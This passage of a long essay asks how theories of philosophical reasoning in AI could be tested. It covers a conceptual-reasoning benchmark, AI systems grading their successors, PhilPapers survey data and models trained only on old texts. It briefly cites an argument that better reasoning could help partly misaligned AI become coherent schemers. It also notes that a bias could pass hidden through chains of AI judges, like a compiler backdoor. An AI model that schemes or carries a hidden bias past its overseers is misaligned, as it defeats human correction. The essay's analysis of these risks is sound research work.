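Some people would not want the project to succeed. The LessWrong writer williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of why current AI systems are safe. On this view, better reasoning would help already somewhat misaligned systems become coherent schemers. Supporters expect the work to help safety research more than it helps scheming. Better scores on LMCA can't settle the disagreement, since they would show only that a model had become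 better at judging arguments.

### AIs that judge their successors

People can rate arguments only up to a point. If an AI became much better at philosophy than the raters, they might mark down its best arguments because they couldn't follow them. Matthew Adelstein, the philosopher who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, proposed in 2026 to deal with this by having each generation of AI judge the next:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
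2. Developers use the grades to produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The plan depends on the assumption that people can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. Adelstein's example is Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last half century, whose skill is much easier to see than to match. The same seems true of chess and music, but listeners can hear a finished performance, whereas a reader who can't follow an argument may have trouble telling whether it is too deep for them or confused.

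The LMCA results from 2025 are a little discouraging. When models had to pick the better of two objections to the same position, some of the weakest did no better than chance. Models that are bad at philosophy also seem to be bad at judging it. This doesn't refute Adelstein's argument, which requires only that each judge can recognize work slightly better than its own. Researchers could test this by having a weaker model grade the arguments of a somewhat stronger one, while experts who are better than both check the grades.

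The later steps are harder to test because no better expert is available. Suppose each generation's grades correlate at 0.9 with the grades the previous generation would give, and that the differences are independent. The correlation with human grades would fall to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, after five generations and to about 0.35 after ten. Accumulated errors would produce this decline, but so could the plan's success, because better judges would also disagree with human judges more and more. An early bias could also pass from one generation to the next without causing any disagreement, like the backdoor in Ken Thompson's compilers.

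Adelstein allows that the plan may not work. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally good philosophers, he says, in which case grading for skill could lead to either one. He also accepts that the ability to recognize good philosophy may at some level stop exceeding the ability to do it, though he would be surprised if this happened abruptly. His idea of looking for convergence among AI models would help most here if the models' training traced back to graders who had little in common.

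Fin Moorhouse discussed the proposal with Adelstein on Forethought's podcast and doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. They also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. The burden of proof seems to be on Adelstein, because a small error that doesn't matter in one round of grading can matter a great deal after twenty.

### What the ratings leave unexplained

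The LMCA instructions contain the beginnings of a normative theory. One rule is that adding a bad argument to a good one usually shouldn't lower an objection's strength. Another is that raters should judge an objection to an ambiguous position mainly by how it does against the plausible reading where it is weakest. A third is that raters should give no credit to a critic who only reports that most philosophers reject the position. Philosophers could dispute each of these rules. They could object to the third, for example, because someone who can't follow a difficult argument may have good reason to care what most experts think of it.

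But the instructions leave the hardest part to the rater. They explain how to combine judgments about whether an objection refutes a claim, but not how to make those judgments. For example, they don't explain why the objection to Aunt Dahlia's second premise succeeds and the one to her first fails, so the raters had to judge that themselves. A proof checker doesn't require such judgments, because logicians have given it a rule for every step.

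For now, the index is mainly a step toward capability. Developers could improve a model until it reached the ceiling of 91 without anyone learning how it recognizes a good objection. The ratings could still be useful to someone with a theory, who would otherwise have only their own examples to test it on. If a short list of rules predicted the ratings of new arguments about as well as Opus 5 does, that would be a much bigger advance toward a theory than a higher score from a larger model.

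## What could such a theory predict, and has anything been tested?

Rules that predicted the raters' scores would forecast only the behavior of a few people at one organization. The prediction milestone requires a correct forecast about philosophy more widely that rival accounts didn't make. A theory could forecast what philosophers will come to agree on, or which later arguments someone could have found using only what people knew at an earlier date. It could also forecast whether AI systems that are good at science will be good at philosophy, and when separately built models of philosophy will reach the same answers. People have based the few forecasts of these kinds so far on experience, earlier experiments and general views about philosophy, not on a theory of how philosophers reason.

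### What will philosophers agree on?

If good philosophical reasoning leads toward the truth, the people who do it should agree more over time. David Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, turned this into a test. The test is to measure how much agreement has grown on questions that philosophers considered big at some past date, such as whether people have free will, and then to do the same for mathematics and the natural sciences. The questions have to be old, because disagreement is part of what makes a question seem big today. Chalmers thinks philosophers have made real progress but have converged much less than scientists.

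One measure he suggests compares how often two people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. If a question has two possible answers and "chance" means tossing a coin, the measure comes to

agreement = (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of people who accept the more popular answer. A 60–40 split scores only 0.04, an 80–20 split scores 0.36, and a 99–1 split scores 0.96. So a theory that predicts convergence in this sense has to predict something close to unanimity.

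Chalmers predicted that surveys of philosophers and scientists from 1809 and 1909, if we had them, would show much less convergence in philosophy than in science. Nobody surveyed philosophers in those years, so he compared two old lists of problems as a partial substitute. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven others. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

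Better data are available from 2009, when David Bourget and Chalmers asked members of 99 leading philosophy departments 30 questions, and 931 people answered. The most popular view had less than 60% support on 23 of the questions. A second survey repeated the questions in 2020. The table compares answers from similar departments in the two years.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The external world exists and people can know about it | 82% | 83% |
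| God doesn't exist | 73% | 74% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59% | 63% |
| The mind is physical | 57% | 57% |
| Some moral claims are objectively true | 56% | 60% |
| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | 31% | 31% |
| Take one box | 21% | 20% |

Almost half of the philosophers chose neither option in Newcomb's problem, many because they didn't know it well enough or were undecided. Among philosophers in the larger 2020 sample who knew the problem, 39% would take both boxes and 31% would take one, so Dai's guess that the profession is about evenly divided was not far off. But *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, of 48 decision theorists, 73% would take both boxes, the answer Dai thinks is wrong, and 21% would take one.

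Supporters of a theory that endorsed one-boxing would have to explain why studying Newcomb's problem seems to lead people away from the answer they consider right. It may be that people who already favor two-boxing are more likely to become decision theorists. A similar selection effect probably exists in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The surveys can't show whether studying the problem changes people's answers or whether they differed beforehand, but a researcher could investigate this by asking graduate students about Newcomb's problem before and after they study decision theory. The theory's supporters would have to state their prediction before the study.

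Opinion moved very little between the two surveys. On the 21 questions with two possible answers, the average shift from one answer to the other was about two percentage points. A 2009 forecast of no change would therefore have been very accurate, so a theory gets little credit for matching it. A theory would deserve more credit for predicting the larger shifts. The largest was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for "knowing" something are the same in every context.

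Even a correct forecast of such a shift might be weak evidence about how philosophers reason. Most views moved by less than two points among the people who answered both surveys, which suggests that philosophers rarely change their minds. Much of the larger change came from younger philosophers who had joined these departments since 2009. A theory of philosophical reasoning should predict which arguments persuade people, but the results of surveys of a whole profession also depend on who retires and who gets hired.

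### How well do philosophers forecast?

A theory would have to predict philosophers' answers better than philosophers themselves do, which is a low standard. In 2009, 216 philosophers from the 99 departments also estimated how their colleagues would answer. Bourget and Chalmers found that the estimates were off by about 15 percentage points on average, excluding people who chose neither side. On the 21 questions with two answers, the average error works out at 16.5 points, compared with 17.4 for someone who guessed 50–50 every time.

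The group did better than its members, since averaging everyone's estimates first reduces the typical miss on those questions to about 10 points. For Newcomb's problem, the average estimate was that 60.0% would take both boxes, and the true figure was 59.6%. Individuals still missed by about 16 points on that question, but their errors canceled out. The errors didn't cancel for the claim that some sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what their words mean. The average estimate was an even split, but 71% of those who took a side accepted the claim. The philosophers might have tried harder with an incentive. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers say they considered a prize for the best forecaster but didn't want to encourage people to guess.

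These were estimates of current opinion, which is easier to forecast than changes in opinion. Chalmers makes a start on forecasting change when he explains why philosophers don't converge. Arguments in mathematics and science can start from premises that almost nobody would deny, but an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. They then defend a more sophisticated version of their old view, and the disagreement continues.

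If this is right, arguments against a specific claim should settle debates more often than arguments for a general theory, since a single clear case can be enough. After Gettier, philosophers largely agreed that justified true belief isn't the same as knowledge, but they didn't agree on what knowledge is. Arguments should also move undecided people more than committed ones, which Chalmers has noticed with his own arguments. He already knew of such cases when he proposed the explanation, so they are weak evidence for it. A better test would be to have raters judge how hard it would be to deny the premises of each of a hundred new papers, then check ten years later which papers' conclusions had gained support.

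Chalmers doesn't regard his account as complete. He considers seven deeper explanations, including the popular one that questions stop counting as philosophy once people find a method for answering them. He points out that this doesn't explain why the remaining questions were harder to answer than the ones that were reclassified. He thinks a full explanation would describe both what is distinctive about philosophical questions and what about human minds makes them hard for us. A theory of philosophical reasoning would presumably have to explain at least the second.

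Such a theory could also predict that philosophers converge faster in fields where they build on one another's results. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes how philosophers divide big questions into small ones, as scientists do, but are very reluctant to take other experts' findings for granted, so they can't easily combine the small answers into a large one. Someone could check the prediction by counting how often papers in each field use an earlier result without arguing for it again.

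Convergence may also be a late sign of progress. Daily Nous' *In Which Areas of Philosophy Should We Expect Faster Progress?* (2023) compares philosophy to building a house, where a lot of work comes before the first wall. The comparison is reasonable, but a theory's defenders could use it to excuse any amount of disagreement unless they also specify earlier signs of progress.

### Are reactions to cases stable?

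A theory that treats people's reactions to imagined cases as evidence, as most accounts of conceptual analysis do, must predict that those reactions are reasonably stable. If people's verdict on the stopped-clock case depended on who was asking or what day it was, it would be poor evidence about knowledge. Experimental philosophers study such reactions with surveys. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova et al., 2018) reports that 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 of these studies and got the same result in about 70% of them. Daily Nous reports that the rate differed radically between types of study, so a theory could gain support by predicting which types replicate.

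Some early studies seemed to show that different demographic groups have very different intuitions. Joshua Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across both Demographic Groups and Situations* that later evidence suggests otherwise. This is encouraging for conceptual analysis, though stable intuitions can still be wrong.

At least one clear exception affects professional philosophers. The 2020 survey asked them both whether to divert the trolley and whether to push the man off the bridge. Of those who wouldn't push him, about a third also refused to divert the trolley if they had answered the bridge question first, compared with about a sixth if they had answered the trolley question first. The organizers had written down in advance that the order of these two questions might matter, so this was a successful forecast about philosophers. But earlier experiments had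 already found the same effect, so the forecast wasn't novel by Lakatos's standard. The organizers also checked nine other pairs of related questions for order effects and found none that stood out from chance.

Among philosophers who answered both the 2009 survey and the later one, support for diverting the trolley fell from 75% to 67%. Some may have changed their minds, but others may have answered differently only because they first saw the question about the bridge, which wasn't in the 2009 survey. A forecast of philosophers' opinions therefore has to specify how the questions will be asked.

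Researchers also disagree about whether the results of such studies are ever surprising. Dunaway and colleagues reported in 2013 that they are not. If so, a theory could predict little that philosophers don't already expect. Shen-yi Liao replies in *Are Philosophers Good Intuition Predictors?* that this argument conflates several questions about what counts as surprising. Researchers could avoid much of the dispute by recording philosophers' guesses before each study and crediting a theory only where its predictions are more accurate than those guesses.

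### Hiding part of the past

Forecasts about future agreement take decades to check. Researchers can run a faster test by training a language model only on texts written before some date and seeing whether it arrives at a later discovery. Ordinary models don't work for this because, as Pavel Panchekha points out, their training texts already cover calculus, evolution and relativity.

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a model of this type called Talkie. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), they trained its 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931.

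Simon Willison lists some of the questions the model's developers want to study. They have measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events are to the model. They also ask whether it can learn to program, and whether such models can invent things from after their cutoff date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had asked whether a model trained only on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a smaller model that Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900 to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics.

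*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a less demanding method, which keeps modern models but turns scientific discoveries into puzzles without the field's usual vocabulary. A model may still recognize a famous problem despite the new wording. This would be a serious worry with the stopped clock example, which appears in many introductions to philosophy.

These projects concern science, programming and historical events. A trial in philosophy could work like this:

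1. Researchers choose arguments that appeared after the cutoff and that nearly all philosophers now accept. Chalmers once asked philosophers online for examples, and Goodman's argument against a purely formal logic of induction was among the candidates. For Talkie, that argument and Gettier's would both be late enough.
2. They add some claims that have survived every known objection, so that a model can't succeed by attacking everything.
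3. They give the same neutral instruction for every claim, such as "Say whether this is correct, and why", and fix the number of attempts in advance.
4. Judges who don't know which claims later fell grade the answers.
5. Before anyone runs the model, supporters of a theory write down which arguments it should find, and in what order.

Without the last step, the trial would measure only the model's capability. For example, a theory might imply that a thinker finds counterexamples from everyday life, like the stopped clock, before formal results. One such result is David Lewis's proof that the probability of "if *A* then *B*" can't in general equal the probability of *B* given *A*. If models repeatedly found Lewis's proof first, that would be evidence against the theory.

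### Leaks

Later knowledge can get into such a trial in several ways. For example, a library may list a book under its original date when the scan is of a later edition with a modern introduction. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* mentions leaks of this general kind as one of the difficulties with Talkie. Even very small leaks could matter. If 99.999% of Talkie's text had the right date, the rest would still come to 2.6 million tokens, enough to hold Gettier's three-page paper more than a thousand times.

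Training after the first stage is another risk. Developers usually teach a model to converse by giving it examples, and a modern model that writes or grades those examples may pass on modern ideas.

The largest leak may come from the researchers themselves. Someone who asks a model whether a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge has already done much of Gettier's work, because part of his achievement was to see that the question was worth asking. If a researcher generates 10,000 answers and picks out the one that resembles Gettier's paper, the researcher has done the evaluating and the model has only done what Dai calls proposing.

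Researchers can check for leaked text by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to descriptions of events before and after the cutoff. Later events should get lower probabilities, and if they don't, later text has leaked in. Researchers could also train a second, otherwise identical model on the same text plus one copy of Gettier's paper. If it did much better than the original, that would show that even a single copy makes a difference, and they would have to search the training text very carefully.

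Some earlier writing is legitimate background for the model but still makes the test easier. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell imagined a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B, but only because he wrongly thinks the late Prime Minister was Balfour. The belief is true, because the late Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but Russell concluded that the man doesn't know it. This is close to the point Gettier made half a century later. If Talkie produced a Gettier case, researchers would have to ask whether it had reasoned its way there or adapted Russell's example, though human philosophers also adapt what they read.

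A failure would also be hard to interpret, because Talkie is small by current standards and a larger model with the same cutoff might succeed. There may not be enough old text to train one.

### Will skill at science carry over?

Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy leads to a different forecast. He thinks philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. In his view, philosophers study knowledge itself rather than the word "knowledge", just as ornithologists study birds. He also thinks they make progress through small contributions by thousands of people, some great and some mediocre, rather than through a series of visionary leaps.

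*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* concludes that if people can build AI systems that automate the other sciences, they can also build ones that automate philosophy. If the methods of philosophy and the other sciences overlap a great deal, an AI that can use one set should be able to use the other. And if progress comes in small steps, thousands of copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once. Its author wanted this view to get a hearing but thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

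Dai expects philosophy to be harder for AI than science. He wrote in 2023 that people's methods in science and philosophy don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. In his reply to the 2026 post, he argued that we understand mathematics and science better than philosophy, which has let people partly formalize them, make faster progress in them and build AI systems that are good at them. If philosophy is just another science, Williamson needs to explain why it lags in all three respects.

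A commenter on the post suggested, as an explanation, that scientists can define their basic terms and then proceed, while philosophers have to keep examining the concepts they use. Another participant answered that scientists also understand the world through concepts that might mislead them, so the difference may be one of degree. If it is, AI should also do badly in the sciences wherever basic concepts are disputed, as with the concept of a species.

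In 2023, someone asked Dai whether people who are good at science and people who are good at philosophy are really so different, since he is good at programming and cryptography himself. He replied that cryptographers are often highly intelligent and careful, yet most don't seem to be particularly good philosophers. But most cryptographers have had little practice at philosophy, and Dai relied on his own judgment of who is good at it. It would be fairer to give cryptographers and philosophers the same training in rating arguments and compare their results on new ones.

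### Mathematics and open-ended work in 2026

At first sight, recent progress in AI looks more like what Dai expected. By late 2026 AI systems had advanced further in mathematics, where a computer can often check the result, than in open-ended research, where somebody has to judge which questions are worth asking and whether the findings matter.

Benchmark scores don't show how much worse AI is at philosophy than at mathematics, because nobody knows how to convert points on one scale into points on the other. The best score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026 was 73.6. If a model solved 95% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, it wouldn't follow that AI was 21 points worse at philosophy. The mathematics score is a share of problems with known answers, while the index score depends mostly on a correlation with human ratings and has a ceiling of about 91. A mathematics benchmark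 also usually requires a model to solve problems, whereas most of the index requires it to judge other people's arguments. Either score would be different if the test's developers had picked harder or easier questions.

The comparison also confuses two differences. Philosophy differs from mathematics in its subject, and it also differs in that people usually can't check the answers. Each field has some questions of both types:

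| | People can check the answer | People can only judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Is this proof correct? | Is this new definition worth studying? |
| Philosophy | Are Gödel's axioms about God consistent? | Should anyone accept them? |

If Williamson is right, AI should do about equally well on the two questions in each column. If philosophy is special in some further way, AI should do worse on the philosophical question even when it is as easy to check as the mathematical one. The limited evidence on the first column favors Williamson, since theorem provers found the contradiction in Gödel's notes and models now answer nearly all the questions about decision theory in the index correctly. Dai's worry concerns the second column. A useful trial would have mathematicians grade new definitions and philosophers grade new distinctions, without knowing whether a person or an AI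 had proposed them. Both sides could say beforehand how large a gap they expected.

### Shulman's selection test

Carl Shulman's plan depends on the same assumption about transfer. AIs with different rules for forming beliefs would compete on checkable questions, and the winner would answer the rest. In 2023 he told Dai that AI that does what its developers intend would make it possible to scale up the ways science and prediction markets correct themselves. Many AIs could cross-examine one another, make forecasts and take tests on every subject, including philosophy, far more cheaply than people can. He expected this to produce strong agreement. Dai replied that he hadn't seen the ideas in enough detail to judge them, and that many new ideas in philosophy and AI safety don't work out.

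Selecting AIs for skill on checkable questions improves their philosophy only to the extent that the skill transfers. Let *r* be the correlation, across the AIs, between skill on checkable questions and skill at philosophy. If developers train 100 AIs whose skills follow a bell curve and keep the best on the checkable questions, they can expect it to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on those questions. They can expect it to be *r* times as far above average at philosophy, which is 2 standard deviations if *r* is 0.8 but only half of one if *r* is 0.2. Training more AIs would barely help in the second case. The best of 10,000 would on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean on the checkable questions, but still only about 0.8 above it at philosophy.

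Nobody can measure *r* directly, because that would require scoring answers to questions we can't check. But researchers could measure how skill carries over between subjects where they can check the answers. They might select the AIs that do best in physics and chemistry, then test them on economics or history. If the correlation fell steeply as the subjects became less alike, researchers would have little reason to trust the selected AIs on free will.

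Models with a training cutoff date could bring the trial closer to philosophy. At the end of the nineteenth century, Ernst Mach and others still disputed whether atoms exist, partly on philosophical grounds. Developers could give different rules to several models trained only on texts from before 1900, select the models that do best on questions people could check at the time, and see whether those models conclude that atoms exist. A single case would prove little, but developers could repeat the test on many other historical disputes.

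Shulman's plan could also fail visibly. If two AIs with different rules did equally well on all the checkable questions but disagreed about whether insects deserve moral concern, the selection would have left that question open. The plan implies that such disagreements should become rarer as the tests get harder, and developers could start checking this prediction with the models they have.

### When separate models agree

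In Turing's case, agreement between independent definitions was good evidence that each was right. The commenter under Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and hoped for something similar.

The commenter counted two models as agreeing if each found the other's answer acceptable and not disastrous to adopt, even if the answers differed. This standard is easier to meet than giving the same answer, and may be more useful to people who have to act. But it favors cautious answers. Almost any model would accept "wait and think about it longer", so agreement on that would be little evidence of whether the models reason well. The commenter also wanted to compare the models with people who could reason under protected conditions, and admitted that the optimism behind the plan was not well justified.

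Dai thought the plan could work but was much riskier than alternatives such as gathering the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe place with no time pressure. His objection about untested classes of problems is serious because adding more models can make the danger worse.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a 5% chance of belonging to a class on which every model gives the same wrong answer. On all other questions, each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If three models agree, the chance that they are right is about 89%. If ten models agree, it is only about 67%. Ten independent models would rarely all agree, even on a question they are good at, so their agreement makes a shared mistake more likely. The chance of a shared mistake should be higher for models that learned from the same texts, as the earlier example of three judges with the same teacher suggests.

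A theory could predict where the models will agree and where they will fail together. For instance, it might predict that models taught with ordinary moral judgments will all go wrong about infinite populations, because nobody has experience of them. Researchers could test this by leaving a known class of problems out of everything used to build the models, then checking whether the models still agree on those problems and whether their answers hold up. Repeating this for many classes would give a rough estimate of how often all the models fail on a new class. The estimate would probably be too low, because the classes people have already noticed may be the easier ones.

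The best available substitute for an unknown problem is one that was unknown to the people who wrote the texts a model is built from. Newcomb's problem first appeared in print in 1969, so several teams could each build a model from a different collection of earlier texts and test it on the problem. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice, so they couldn't grade the models on that, but nearly all of them would say that a competent thinker should notice a strong argument on each side. If the models all produced the same choice and none produced the argument for the other, their agreement would be an example of the failure that worries Dai.
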